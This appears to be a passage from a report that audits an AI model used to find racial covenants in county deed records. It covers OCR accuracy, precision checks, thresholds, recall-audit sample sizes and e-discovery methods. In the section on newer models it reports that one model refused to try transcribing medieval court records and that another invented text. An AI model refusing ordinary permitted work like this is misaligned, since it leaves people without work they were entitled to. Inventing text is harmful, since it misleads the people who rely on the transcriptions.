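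If the pages all came from Santa Clara, the test gives recorders in other counties no evidence about how the model would perform on their records. If the pages came from a mix of counties, the test gives some evidence, but the article includes only one overall score, so nobody outside the team could tell if the model had missed three pages from the same Texas county.

*Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of research on detecting abuse, describes one study in which how well a model worked on new data depended more on the source of the text than on the sampling method. If the same holds for deeds, a change of county could reduce recall more than the keyword seeding does. RegLab warns that accuracy may fall where deeds have a different language or format, and recommends a separate validation in each jurisdiction.

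In a similar project, Pyo and Jiao tested their own covenant detector on deeds from six counties in Minnesota and Wisconsin and measured a lower recall, 91.73%, with about a quarter fewer false positives. They used a different model on different pages, so the gap does not show whether RegLab's model is better or worse, but it suggests that 99% recall should not be taken for granted on this task.

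### Newer models on old records

The language models in the comparison date from 2023, although the team did the work in mid-2024 and released the fine-tuned version that October. Since then, vision-language models, which read page images without a separate OCR step, have become much better at old documents. They could help with the handwritten deeds from before 1902, which Santa Clara left out.

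Researchers usually measure such reading by the character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or change to correct the text, divided by the number of characters in the correct version. The rate can exceed 100% if a model produces a lot of extra text.

*Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), a paper on archival documents, cites a 2024 study that found error rates of 5% to 7% on English manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. These are the most encouraging figures for county recorders, but if 6% of characters were misread and the errors were independent, a nine-letter word such as "Caucasian" would be transcribed correctly only about 57% of the time. A word search would therefore miss many occurrences, though a language model that uses the rest of the sentence would miss fewer.

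Results are much worse on harder collections. In *METATR* (2026), a multilingual test that includes some medieval documents, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with error rates of 17.6% on printed pages and 28.5% on handwritten ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second on handwriting, at 31.2%. Smaller open models, which a county could run on its own machines without sending records to an outside company, fell much further behind on handwriting than on print.

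*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) tested general models on transcribing medieval court records. As of December 2025, GPT-5.1 could not transcribe them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to try, and Grok 4.1 made up a text. Gemini 3 Pro produced an acceptable transcription of three cases, returned nothing for two, and got the number of lines wrong in nine. Its accuracy also varied between attempts at the same case. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced no usable transcription, so progress is fast. American deeds from the 1890s should be far easier to transcribe, but a county would still want to check whether a second run gives the same result.

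Page layout affects accuracy, as handwriting does. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made the fewest errors on historical print. Several weaker models did much worse on pages with complicated layouts or many lines, and deed books have many lines to a page.

Vision-language models also sometimes invent plausible text, which older OCR rarely does. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human research assistants on German patent records from 1877 to 1918. The model came closer to the correct text in 27 of 41 files, but it invented part of the title of one patent. When docTR fails, it leaves garbled words such as "aeknaledged", so a reader knows to check the scan, but an invented phrase looks fine. Staff who look at the original page will catch an invented covenant, but if the model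 replaces a half-legible covenant with a plausible rule about fences, nobody will have a reason to check the scan.

Specialized models have had trouble with documents unlike their training data. *CHURRO* (2025) introduced a small open model trained on 155 historical collections, which *Quid est VERITAS?* describes as more accurate than commercial alternatives at a fraction of the cost. On medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, however, *ATHAAR* (2026) measured character error rates of 75% to 120% for CHURRO without worked examples, largely because the model failed to stop at the end of the text. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, stayed between 16% and 22%. A deed from the next county is much closer to RegLab's training pages than an Arabic treatise is to CHURRO's, so there is no reason to expect error rates that high. But RegLab's model is also small and specialized, and its excellent scores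 are on pages that resemble its training data.

None of this newer work measures whether a model can find a covenant, and RegLab's 739 pages could no longer show which model does it best. The fine-tuned Mistral model missed only three or four of them, so even a perfect model would improve on it by only three or four pages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A more useful test would include clauses that never mention race, scans on which OCR fails, and deeds from counties not in the model's training data.

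## Checks on the full Santa Clara run

The RegLab team ran its model on Santa Clara County's own archive and found roughly 8,600 deeds with racial covenants, dated from 1907 to 1974. The run also produced a kind of false positive that had not appeared in the 739 test pages. After correcting for it, the team checked 200 of the remaining flags and found that 198 were right. This is good evidence about false positives, but the team did not report a similar check of the pages the model had not flagged, so the full run provides very little evidence about how many covenants were missed.

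### What the run produced

The OCR software took 294 hours on four graphics processors to turn 7.2 million page images into text, according to *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, and the model took about another week. The dates of the covenants fit the known history. The preprint counts 62 in 1917, the year the Supreme Court struck down racial zoning, more than 600 in 1928, and a drop of nearly 75% after *Shelley v. Kraemer* in 1948. The few matches after 1970 are mostly older deeds refiled for reference. Random false flags would not produce this pattern, but the pattern would look the same if the model had missed one covenant in ten, spread evenly over the years.

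The preprint covers an earlier version of the run, which found about 7,500 deeds in 5.2 million pages. The extra 2 million pages in the published article added only about 1,100 deeds, or 0.55 per 1,000 pages, compared with 1.4 per 1,000 before. The count for Redwood Estates, a mountain community near Los Gatos, fell from 796 to 771. The team may have removed duplicates or false flags, or matched some deeds to a different place, but Surani and colleagues do not explain the change. A county that runs the software twice should keep a record of every flag that disappears, in case the first run was right.

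The team also used old subdivision maps to locate the restricted properties, and placed 81.9% of them to within several blocks. It checked 50 of these locations and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

### Clauses that forbid discrimination

When the team spot-checked flagged deeds, it found some false positives from the 1960s and 1970s. Several came from "fair housing" clauses, which cite the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and forbid discrimination. One began, "No owner shall, either directly or indirectly, forbid or restrict the conveyance" of a unit, and went on to list race, color, religion, ancestry and national origin. The training data contained nothing like this. The model made the mistake particularly where the OCR text was poor, probably because the rest of such a clause looks a lot like a racial covenant if the OCR garbles "No owner shall".

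The team removed the false flags from the model's output in two ways instead of retraining it on fair housing clauses. It set the confidence threshold at 0.75, because more than 90% of the false flags from these later decades scored below that and no known correct flag did. It also dropped any flagged covenant that contained the phrase "fair housing".

The phrase filter probably removes few real covenants, but it could remove some. Suppose a homeowners' association refiled its 1938 rules in 1972, with the racial clause intact and a fair housing notice added below. If the model copied out both passages together, the filter would discard the racial clause along with the notice. Mixed documents like this may exist, since most matches from after 1970 are old deeds that were refiled.

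The filter can also let false flags through. If it searches for the exact phrase, it will miss a fair housing clause in which the OCR has misspelled "housing", and the model was most prone to flagging these clauses wrongly when the scan was poor. It will also miss a clause that forbids discrimination in other words. Surani and colleagues do not say how many flags the filter removed, but they describe the false flags as few, so reading all the removed ones would probably not take long.

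Fair housing clauses will be a bigger problem in newer records. About 18 million of the county's 24 million documents date from 1980 or later, when such clauses were common.

### Covenants below the threshold

The finding that no correct flag scored below 0.75 is weaker than it sounds, because the team checked only deeds that the model had already flagged. Before the team set the threshold, the model presumably flagged any page where "yes" outscored "no", meaning a score above 0.5. The check could therefore find a covenant that scored 0.6, but not one that scored 0.3.

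The held-out test shows that real covenants can score below the threshold. The team used the same 0.75 threshold in that test, and the model missed three or four pages with covenants, so those pages must have scored 0.75 or less. This supports the team's suspicion, stated in the preprint, that a few unusual covenants lie below the threshold. It does not contradict the team's claim about "true positives", because that claim covers only covenants that the model had flagged.

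Surani and colleagues describe the model as "well-calibrated", but their evidence indicates that its scores between 0.5 and 0.75 were too high. If a model is calibrated, about 60% of the pages that it scores at 0.60 contain a covenant. Well over half of the pages between 0.5 and 0.75 would then contain covenants, and the threshold would discard all of them. The team knew of none in that range, which is a good reason to use the threshold.

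The threshold could also remove some of the covenants that are hardest to find by other means, because a badly scanned covenant gives the model less text to go on and may get a low score. A county could have staff read every page that scores between 0.5 and 0.75, though Surani and colleagues do not report how many pages that would be. Staff would still not see the covenants to which the model had answered "no".

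### The check of 200 flags

The team drew 200 flags at random from its final list, after both repairs, and found that two were false. Precision in the sample was therefore 99%, with a 95% confidence interval of 96.4% to 99.7%. The interval comes from Wilson's formula, where p is the share of correct flags in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

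On a list of 8,600 deeds, that would mean about 86 false flags, with a plausible range of roughly 25 to 310. Even 310 would be manageable for the recorder's staff and counsel to weed out. This check is better evidence of precision than the held-out test, because the flags come from a real archive in which covenants are rare.

However, the 99% precision applies to the list as a whole, and most of the covenants date from before 1950. If flags from the 1960s and 1970s made up 2% of the list, a sample of 200 would contain about four of them. Even if half of the flags from those decades were wrong, overall precision would fall by only one percentage point. A county that wants to know how the model handles later records needs a separate sample from those years. The check also did not measure whether the highlighted passages had the right start and end points, which matters for redaction.

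The check may not cover the whole run. The preprint reports the same result, two false flags out of 200, for the earlier list of 7,500 deeds. The team may have drawn a new sample and found two false flags again, which would happen about 27% of the time if true precision is 99%. More likely, the article repeats the first check, in which case the sample included no flags from the 2 million pages the team added later.

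### What the attorneys confirmed

By the time of the article, attorneys had confirmed more than 5,200 of the identified covenants, or about 60% of the list. Their decisions are a useful check because they were not part of the team that built the model. The confirmations also set a lower bound on precision, since about 60% of the list would be correct even if every remaining flag were false. The sample of 200 gives a much higher estimate, but that estimate is subject to sampling error, unlike the count of confirmed covenants.

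Other published totals are older. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers use AI to map racial covenants within Santa Clara County* (2024) reported that the county had recorded 4,500 of 7,500 "potential" covenants and was still confirming the rest. KQED's *Stanford AI Model Helps Locate Racist Deeds in Santa Clara County* gives about the same numbers. Santa Clara County Counsel's undated page *Removing racist restrictions from real estate documents* mentions almost 2,000 approved redactions and is presumably older still. Neither the county nor RegLab appears to have published a newer total or a later audit.

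| Source | Deeds on the list | Approved, confirmed or recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara County Counsel, undated | Not given | Almost 2,000 |
| The Stanford Daily, November 2024 | 7,500 | 4,500 |
| Preprint, 2025 | About 7,500 | Over 4,500 |
| Article, 2026 | About 8,600 | Over 5,200 |

None of these sources gives the number of redactions that counsel refused. The refusal rate would be zero if counsel reviewed only the 5,200 redactions they approved, but 13% if they reviewed 6,000. A 13% rate would be hard to reconcile with 99% precision unless most of the refusals were for badly drawn redactions, which a county would also want to know about.

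The county could probably work out the number. It sends documents to counsel through DocuSign, an electronic signature service, so there should be a record of each decision.

Because staff check the flags before counsel does, a useful report would give both the number of flags staff rejected and the number of redactions counsel refused. If staff sent counsel the clearest covenants first, the roughly 3,400 deeds still waiting would include more of the doubtful ones.

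### Looking for missed covenants

Surani and colleagues do not report a random sample of unflagged pages from the full run. They had read some unflagged pages to collect training examples, but this did not produce an estimate of missed covenants in the archive. Covenants are so rare that a useful sample would have to be large.

The team could have done a check that took less work: looking up in the model's output the roughly 400 covenants that two employees found in the county's manual pilot. The employees found them by turning pages, so they should include ones with odd wording or bad scans that a keyword search would miss. If the model had flagged all of them, its recall on covenants of that kind would very likely be above 99%. The team would have to leave out any pages it had used in training, and the check would not cover covenants that the employees missed.

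The team seems to have made part of this comparison, because it reports that the model found some covenants that manual reviewers had overlooked. It does not report how many covenants the reviewers had found but the model missed.

A county could also look for gaps within subdivisions. Developers reused wording, and in Redwood Estates the covenants probably covered the whole town. If the model flagged a seller's deeds for the lots on either side of a third lot but not the same seller's deed for that lot, someone should read the unflagged deed. This would mostly find misses caused by poor scans or missing pages, since the model had already recognized the wording in the neighboring deeds.

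According to the preprint's limitations section, the system "does not have perfect recall", but human reviewers might do no better, since they get tired and miss things. That may well be true, but it gives a county no estimate of how many covenants remain in its records.

The preprint also mentions, as a backstop, that California law requires title companies, escrow companies and real estate agents to notify owners about covenants and help with redaction. San José Spotlight's *Los Gatos resident aims to erase racist language in Santa Clara County* reported that owners' requests had led to fewer than a dozen redactions in the county, and that residents have trouble finding the documents. The county should compare each request with the model's list to identify covenants that the model missed in records it searched.

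### Model recall and program recall

Even a perfect model can find covenants only in the pages it receives. The recall of the county's whole program is the share of all unlawful covenants in its records that the county finds. Before staff or counsel make any mistakes, it is roughly

program recall = c × s × m

where c is the share of covenants that are in the records searched, s is the share of those that are on readable scans, and m is the model's recall on readable pages. With invented values of 95%, 97% and 99%, program recall would be about 91%. Nobody has published c or s for Santa Clara County.

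The handwritten deeds from before 1902 probably contain few racial covenants. The model found none from 1902 to 1906, the first five years of its range, although the scans from those years may be among the hardest to read. Some earlier deeds could have clauses against Chinese buyers, since the county had 2,723 Chinese residents in 1890 and only 1,064 in 1910. KQED reported that the employees who began the manual search would read the records from 1850 to 1901 themselves.

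New racial covenants should be very rare after 1980, but old ones can reappear when someone refiles an earlier deed. The Stanford Daily reported that the county still had to search the post-1980 records as of November 2024. San José Spotlight reported that the county had searched about 25% of its 24 million documents and aimed to finish by 2027. That share matches the 6 million documents from before 1980.

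Some pages from before 1980 may also be missing from the run. In a footnote about copying fees, Surani and colleagues assume an average of 2.5 pages per deed, which would make 7.2 million pages about 2.9 million deeds, but elsewhere they put the county's holdings from before 1980 at 6 million. The average may be wrong for older deeds, but a county should compare its scans with its index before it treats a search as complete.

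It is also unclear how many of the 7.2 million pages the software could read. The article gives their dates as 1865 to 1980 in one place and 1907 to 1978 in another. If the first range is right, the total includes handwritten pages that the OCR cannot read. Surani and colleagues do not report how many pages produced blank or unusable text, but a county could estimate this number from the OCR output.

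The law also requires the county to redact covenants on grounds other than race, but the team did not design the search for traits such as age, disability or family status, so program recall is lower still. The preprint mentions a clause that allowed a building "to be occupied by only one family", which the team considers plausibly a restriction on family status. It may equally be a rule about the type of building. One chance find gives almost no indication of how many such clauses the model would miss.

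Recall by document can also differ from recall by home. In the preprint's count, 412 neighborhood-wide documents covered 18,871 lots, an average of 46 each, while 5,612 covenants applied to a single lot. Missing one document of either kind would lower recall by document by the same amount, but missing a neighborhood-wide document would leave dozens of homes with an unredacted covenant.

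## How many unflagged pages an audit must read

To learn how many covenants the model missed, a county has to read many pages that the model did not flag. In Santa Clara County, reading 3,000 unflagged pages and finding no covenants would show only that recall is above about 54%. Showing 95% recall would take about 48,000 such pages, or about 800 hours of reading. Other designs require less reading, and some are worth using, but each covers only part of the archive or relies on an assumption that the audit can't test.

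### The elusion rate and the rule of three

The elusion rate is the share of unflagged pages that contain a covenant after all. In the invented batch of 1,000 pages used earlier to define recall, two of the 976 unflagged pages had a covenant, so the elusion rate was about 0.2%. If F is the number of covenants found, N the number of unflagged pages and e the elusion rate, then

recall = F / (F + eN)

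A county knows F and N once it has checked its flags, but it can learn e only from unflagged pages. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two archives with identical flagged pages. In the first, no unflagged page contains a covenant, and in the second, every unflagged page does. Because the flagged pages are the same, no calculation from them can rule out the second archive. The check of 200 flags in Santa Clara and the attorneys' 5,200 confirmations therefore give no upper bound on the number of misses.

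Suppose staff read n unflagged pages, chosen at random, and find no covenant. The chance of that result is (1 − e)^n. The highest elusion rate that still gives it a 5% chance solves

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = −2.996. For small e, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an audit finds no covenants in n pages, the county can say with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below about 3/n. Each covenant found raises the limit, to about 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 70,000 excluded items and a sample of 300, at the stricter confidence level of 97.5%. If the sample contains no misses, the upper limit for all the excluded items is 853 misses. One miss in the sample raises that limit to 1,287, and two raise it to 1,668.

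The elusion rate can be low even when the software misses most covenants. Because covenants are so rare in Santa Clara, software that flagged nothing there would have an elusion rate of only about 0.1%, and its recall would be zero. A county should convert the rate into a number of missed covenants before it reports anything.

### Santa Clara's figures

The model found 8,600 covenants among 7.2 million pages. If each deed counts as one page, that leaves about 7.19 million pages unflagged. If staff read 3,000 of those and find no covenants, the elusion rate (the share of unflagged pages that contain a covenant) could still be 0.1%, or about 7,200 missed covenants, nearly as many as the model found.

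To show a recall of r, the county has to limit the misses to F(1 − r)/r, which requires

n ≈ 3Nr / (F(1 − r))

| Recall shown | Misses still possible | Pages to read without a find | Hours at a minute a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 7,200 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 80% | 2,150 | 10,000 | 170 |
| 90% | 960 | 22,600 | 380 |
| 95% | 450 | 48,000 | 800 |
| 99% | 87 | 248,000 | 4,100 |

*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* prices manual review at California's 2024 minimum wage of $16 an hour. At that wage, reading 48,000 pages costs about $12,800, though real staff would cost more. The $12,800 is 36 times the $356 it cost to run the model, but under 1% of the $1.9 million the article estimates for reading all 7.2 million pages manually.

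The required sample size depends on the ratio of N to F and hardly at all on the size of the archive. A county with a quarter of Santa Clara's pages and a quarter of its covenants would need a sample of almost the same size, so an audit takes up a larger share of a small county's budget.

The sample sizes in the table also assume that the audit finds no missed covenants. If the model's true recall is 99%, it missed about 87 covenants, and a random sample of 48,000 pages would include at least one of them 44% of the time. The county would then fail to show 95% recall even though the true figure was 99%. An audit that allows one or two missed covenants in the sample is less likely to fail a good system, but it requires reading more pages to show the same recall.

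A better-designed audit could require less reading, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum that holds even if the auditor chooses each page based on the earlier ones. In their proof, m covenants are hidden at random among N unflagged pages. An auditor who reads T pages has at most an mT/N chance of finding one, and an auditor who finds none can't distinguish the archive from one with no missed covenants. To pass a search that missed m covenants at most 5% of the time, and a flawless search at least 95% of the time, the auditor has to read at least 0.9 × N/m pages on average when the search has missed nothing. For 95% recall in Santa Clara, that is about 14,300 pages, or 240 hours. The proof doesn't establish that any audit design can reach this minimum.

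All these figures are correct only if the readers never overlook a covenant. If they catch only 90% of the covenants on the pages they read, the limit on misses must be divided by 0.9, and the sample needed for 95% recall grows from 48,000 pages to about 53,000.

### Reading more where misses are likely

In stratified sampling, auditors divide the unflagged pages into groups and read a larger share of the groups more likely to contain misses. A county could make one group of pages with scores just below the threshold, another of poor scans, and a third of deeds from subdivisions with known covenants. The upper limit on total misses is the sum of the limits for the groups.

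If Santa Clara read the 50,000 most suspicious pages in about 830 hours and found 100 more covenants, the work would be worthwhile because the county could redact them. But 7.14 million pages would remain, and to show 95% recall the county would still need a clean sample of about 47,000 of them, compared with 48,000 before. If it sampled the suspicious pages instead of reading them all, it would also have to divide the 5% allowance for error between that group and the remaining pages. An even split would raise the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7.

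A county that stratifies its audit finds more covenants per hour and usually gets a better estimate of how many are left. Stratifying can't guarantee much about the large remainder, where even an elusion rate of one covenant per 10,000 pages would mean more than 700 missed.

The remainder shrinks only if the county assumes that some pages hold no covenants. If half of the unflagged pages were liens and loan releases, and the county treated them as clean, the required sample would fall by half. That assumption may be reasonable, but the county should still read a few hundred of the excluded pages to check for obvious exceptions.

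Deeds from known subdivisions are hard to pick out because Santa Clara's microfilmed records from before 1980 carry no structured data on owners, locations or parcel numbers. The RegLab team located its flagged deeds by using another language model to extract map names and page numbers from the OCR text. The same method could sort unflagged deeds, but it would work worst on the badly scanned pages where misses are most likely.

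### A batch that people have already read

The county can also run a different kind of test, using its 2022 manual pilot. The pilot's 1,500 or so hours of reading are already done, so the county only has to look up the pilot's roughly 400 covenants in the model's output.

If the model flagged all 400 covenants, the rule of three puts its miss rate on such covenants below 3/400, or 0.75%. If it missed eight, its recall is above about 96%. An audit of unflagged pages would have to be far larger to establish the same bounds.

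The pilot is efficient because its pages contained unusually many covenants. At the archive's rate of about 1.2 per 1,000 pages, an equally large random batch (89,000 pages) would contain only about 106 covenants, and even flagging all of them would establish a recall of only about 97%. The drawback is that the pilot's result applies only to deed books like the ones the employees read. If they read clear typescript from the 1920s, the test would give little information about faint carbon copies from the 1940s.

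Repeated wording weakens the test further. Suppose the 400 covenants came from 40 subdivisions that each used a single form, and the model either recognizes a form every time or never does. The batch would amount to 40 tests instead of 400, and a perfect result would show only that the model recognizes at least about 93% of forms. For the same reason, an audit should draw single pages from all over the archive, even though pulling a few whole reels of film is easier.

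The county could use the same 400 covenants to test the model on bad scans. It could blur or fade copies of those pages in some fixed way, run the software again and count the covenants it no longer flags. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give limits for this kind of stress test, but they hold only for the type of damage the tester chose. The covenants have to come from pages that people read in full, because a set built from the model's own flags would leave out the ones that are hardest for it to detect.

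### Estimating the total from two readers

The pilot and the model were also two separate searches of the same pages, so the overlap between their results gives an estimate of the total. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose people find 400 covenants in a batch, the model finds 410, and 392 are on both lists. The model caught 392 of the people's 400, or 98%. If it caught 98% of all the covenants in the batch, the total is 410/0.98, or about 418. In general,

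total ≈ (found by people × found by the model) / found by both

The two lists together already contain 418 different covenants (400 + 410 − 392), so the estimate implies that practically nothing remains.

That conclusion depends on the two searches missing covenants independently. Suppose the batch also contains 30 covenants that neither people nor the model can recognize, because the film is too dark or the clause never mentions race. These 30 are on neither list, so all three counts and the estimate of 418 stay the same. But the true total is 448, so the model's recall is about 92% instead of 98%.

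Milder overlap biases the estimate in the same direction. If faded pages are harder for both readers, the covenants that people find are mostly the easy ones, and the model finds a larger share of those than of the rest. It seems almost certain that some old deeds are harder for both readers, so a county should treat the two-reader total as a minimum and the recall it implies as a maximum.

A second language model could replace the human reader and cover the whole archive cheaply, but if it read the same OCR text as the first model, it would share every OCR failure. A vision-language model that reads the page image would be a better second reader, and staff could review the pages where the two models disagree. Those disagreements would reveal real misses, but an estimate of total misses based on them would still be too low.

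### How lawyers check a document search

Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for a lawsuit. They have to hand over the "responsive" documents, which the other side is entitled to see, and software usually decides which files anyone reads. The 2018 order *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes in detail how to check for missed documents. The special master in the case, Maura Grossman, co-wrote the glossary that defines the elusion rate.

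The order requires a random sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that the review found responsive, 500 that a human reviewer rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded from human review. A lawyer who knows the case then codes all 3,000 without being told which group any of them came from. The party scales each result up to the size of its group and calculates

recall ≈ found / (found + wrongly rejected by people + never reviewed)

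Under the order, an estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but not decisive. The parties also consider what the missed documents contain. If a substantial number of them are important and new, the review continues and the check is repeated as needed. A party that reviews everything by hand must also check 2,500 of the documents it rejected. Counties that read deeds by hand, as Kings County has begun to do, could use the same rule. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia also set a validation protocol in a later order, *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020).

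The procedure would suit a recorder's office well, but a sample of 2,000 unflagged pages is far too small. If such a sample from Santa Clara contained no covenants, the estimated recall would be 100%, but the rule of three would put the 95% lower confidence bound at only about 44%. If it contained one, the estimate would be about 3,600 missed covenants and a recall of about 71%. Even if the model had missed half of all the covenants, the sample would contain none of them about 9% of the time.

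The sample works in litigation because responsive documents are usually far more common than covenants. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyze a test on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and found 73 responsive, or 7.3%. At Santa Clara's rate, someone would have to read about 61,000 random pages to find 73 covenants. Some litigation targets are rarer. For the topics in a 2009 research exercise on company email, between 0.3% and 1.5% of the messages were responsive, which is still roughly 3 to 12 times the rate of covenants in Santa Clara.

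The law firm Redgrave ran the opioid test, which compared a generative AI tool with an older machine-learning tool. It reported recall of 87.7% for the generative tool and 64.4% for the older one. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so the 95% interval for the generative tool's recall is wide, from 77.9% to 94.2%.

Cormack and Grossman object that the two figures measure different things, because the older tool's figure counted a document only if a contract lawyer also marked it responsive. Those lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. With the lawyers' filter applied to both tools, the generative tool reached 59.5% and the older one 64%. Without it, they reached 88% and 97%, although at that level people would have had to read far more documents with the older tool. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the comparison because they designed older methods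 that they found did as well or better, but their point about the filter holds. In a county, a covenant that the model flags and a clerk wrongly rejects stays on record just like one the model missed, so an audit should include the rejected flags.

The expert's judgment can also be wrong. One common measure of agreement divides the number of documents that both reviewers mark responsive by the number that at least one marks responsive. In the studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35, and one reviewer who judged the same documents twice scored between 0.60 and 0.81. Readers should agree much more often than these reviewers did when deciding whether a deed bars people by race. For clauses about families or age, a county may need a lawyer to decide what counts as a miss.

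### When to stop

Legal review teams commonly keep estimating their recall and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that this estimate is often too high by chance. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, true recall at the stopping point averages only about 45%. They propose fixing in advance how many relevant documents from a random sample the search has to find. For 95% recall at 95% confidence, the smallest such test is a sample of 59 covenants, all of which the search must find. Collecting 59 covenants at random in Santa Clara would mean reading about 49,000 pages, close to the 48,000 unflagged pages above.

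A county could make this mistake by lowering its threshold step by step and rechecking the same sample until the result looks good. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a valid way to choose a threshold. The county sets its maximum number of misses and the thresholds it will test in advance, for instance 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. It tests 0.25 first, since that flags the most pages, then moves up and stops at the first failure. It can use the last threshold that passed with the full 95% confidence, and it can use the same sample for all three tests.

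Other rules avoid the large sample by making assumptions. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a method that estimates the number of relevant documents from a statistical model. A county could similarly add up the confidence scores of its unflagged pages. But if the average score were wrong by 0.0001, the estimate for Santa Clara would be off by about 720 covenants.

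Much of the newer work tries to reduce how much reviewers must read. Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trains a single system to stop at whatever recall target the user sets. The methods in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) drop the recall target and stop once the reviewers' question has an answer, which took substantially less reading for comparable results. This makes sense in medicine, where one more study may barely change the average effect of a treatment, but not for covenants, because each missed one affects a particular home and the law requires finding all of them.

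*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes certified recall limits because they ignore the work needed to reach them. That objection applies to counties. In Santa Clara, going from 95% to 99% takes about 3,300 more hours of reading and, if all goes well, finds nothing to redact. Reading suspicious pages would probably be a better use of those hours.

### An audit plan for 2 million pages

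In a county with 2 million typewritten pages, a model that finds covenants at Santa Clara's rate would find about 2,400. A reasonable goal is to show at least 90% recall, with a sample large enough that a good search will usually pass the audit. The county should set the threshold, the sample size and the rule for failing in writing before anyone reads a page.

| Step | Pages | Hours |
|---|---|---|
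| Read the most suspicious unflagged pages: scores just below the threshold and the worst scans | 6,000 | 100 |
| Read a random sample of the other unflagged pages | 48,000 | 800 |
| Mix known covenants into the sample to test the readers | 120 | 2 |
| Reread rejected flags, finds and doubtful pages with a second person | about 600 | 10 |

The total is about 910 hours, or a little over five months for one person. Reading the whole archive would take about 33,000 hours.

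The readers should work from the page images rather than the OCR text, so that the audit also catches covenants the OCR lost. They should set illegible pages aside and count them separately, because those pages can't be assumed to be free of covenants. The 120 known covenants should include faint and oddly worded ones. If the readers catch at least 114, their catch rate is very likely above 90%. If they catch fewer, someone else should reread the sample before the county uses the result.

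| Covenants found in the 48,000 pages | Recall shown at 95% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | Pass |
| 1 | 92% | Pass |
| 2 | 90% | Pass |
| 3 or more | 88% or lower | Fail |

These figures assume perfect readers. If readers catch nine in ten, two finds would show recall of about 89%. A search would pass about 98% of the time if its true recall were 99%, about 42% of the time if it were 95%, and less than 5% of the time if it were 90%.

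If 800 hours is too much, ten similar counties could share the sample and read 4,800 pages each. If they found no missed covenants, the audit would show that recall across the ten is at least 95% on average. The audit would also detect a very poor search, since a county that had missed half its covenants would almost certainly find at least one of them in its own 4,800 pages. But a county with 80% recall would still have about a one in four chance of finding none, so a shared audit can't confirm each county's recall separately.

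The run fails when readers find a third covenant, and they can stop there because more reading could not change the result. A bad search therefore takes less reading to reject. At 70% recall, readers would find the third covenant after about 5,800 pages on average, or roughly 100 hours. The county must read the whole sample before the run can pass, even if the first 10,000 pages contain no covenants.

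Even when a run passes, the county should find out why the model missed each covenant. Two misses from the same reel of film are a reason to read the whole reel. If a run fails, the county can use the misses to decide whether to rescan, lower the threshold or retrain the model. The next audit needs a new random sample, because the county will have adjusted the search to the covenants in the old one.

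## What happened in other counties

Yolo County, California, reported in March 2026 that it had redacted 1,172 documents after a search that Stanford's RegLab helped with for free. RegLab has also worked with San Francisco and with a research project in Reno, Nevada, while Los Angeles County hired a company to run a word search. RegLab reports that its model performs well in the new places without further training, but it gives no separate error rates for them. The number of covenants a county finds is a poor substitute for error rates, because a good search of records with few covenants can produce the same total as a bad search of records with many.

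### Yolo County

Jesse Salinas, Yolo's recorder, presented the results to the county's board of supervisors on March 3. The 1,172 documents affected 58 subdivisions and about 8,187 parcels, according to Yolo County (2026).

Salinas said in Davis Vanguard's *Inside the Effort to Remove Racial Covenants from Yolo County’s Property Records* that the project took four years and cost nearly $1 million. The county already had scans of about 1.5 million records from 1985 onward and only had to make their text searchable. It had to scan the older records, many of them on microfiche. According to Davis Vanguard's *Yolo County Reports Progress Removing Discriminatory Language from Property Records*, the county newly digitized more than 810,000 historical records. Together with the 1.5 million, these make up the 2.3 million documents that the county usually cites. Salinas attributed the cost to digitizing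 and preserving the records. RegLab charged nothing for the search.

The county's presentation has very little information on quality. Salinas, in *Restrictive Covenant Modification Program Update*, credits OCR technology with finding the restrictive language and lists Stanford as a partner, along with First American Title, whose CovenantGuard software Riverside County uses. The slides do not show which partner did which task, so the 1,172 documents may have come from more than one search and cannot clearly be attributed to RegLab's model.

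The slides also give a single number for both the documents the county identified and the documents it modified. County counsel reviewed each modification, so either counsel refused none of them or, more likely, the county counted only the approved ones. The slides omit the number of flags, the number of refusals, and how staff checked the flags. The county would have reported the same total whether the software flagged 1,200 documents, for a precision of about 98%, or 2,400, for a precision of about 49%.

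There is no particular reason to doubt the total, since state law requires every modification to carry the same title in the public index. But the press release and both news articles should be counted as one source, because they all draw on Salinas, who ran the program and had lobbied for the state law behind it.

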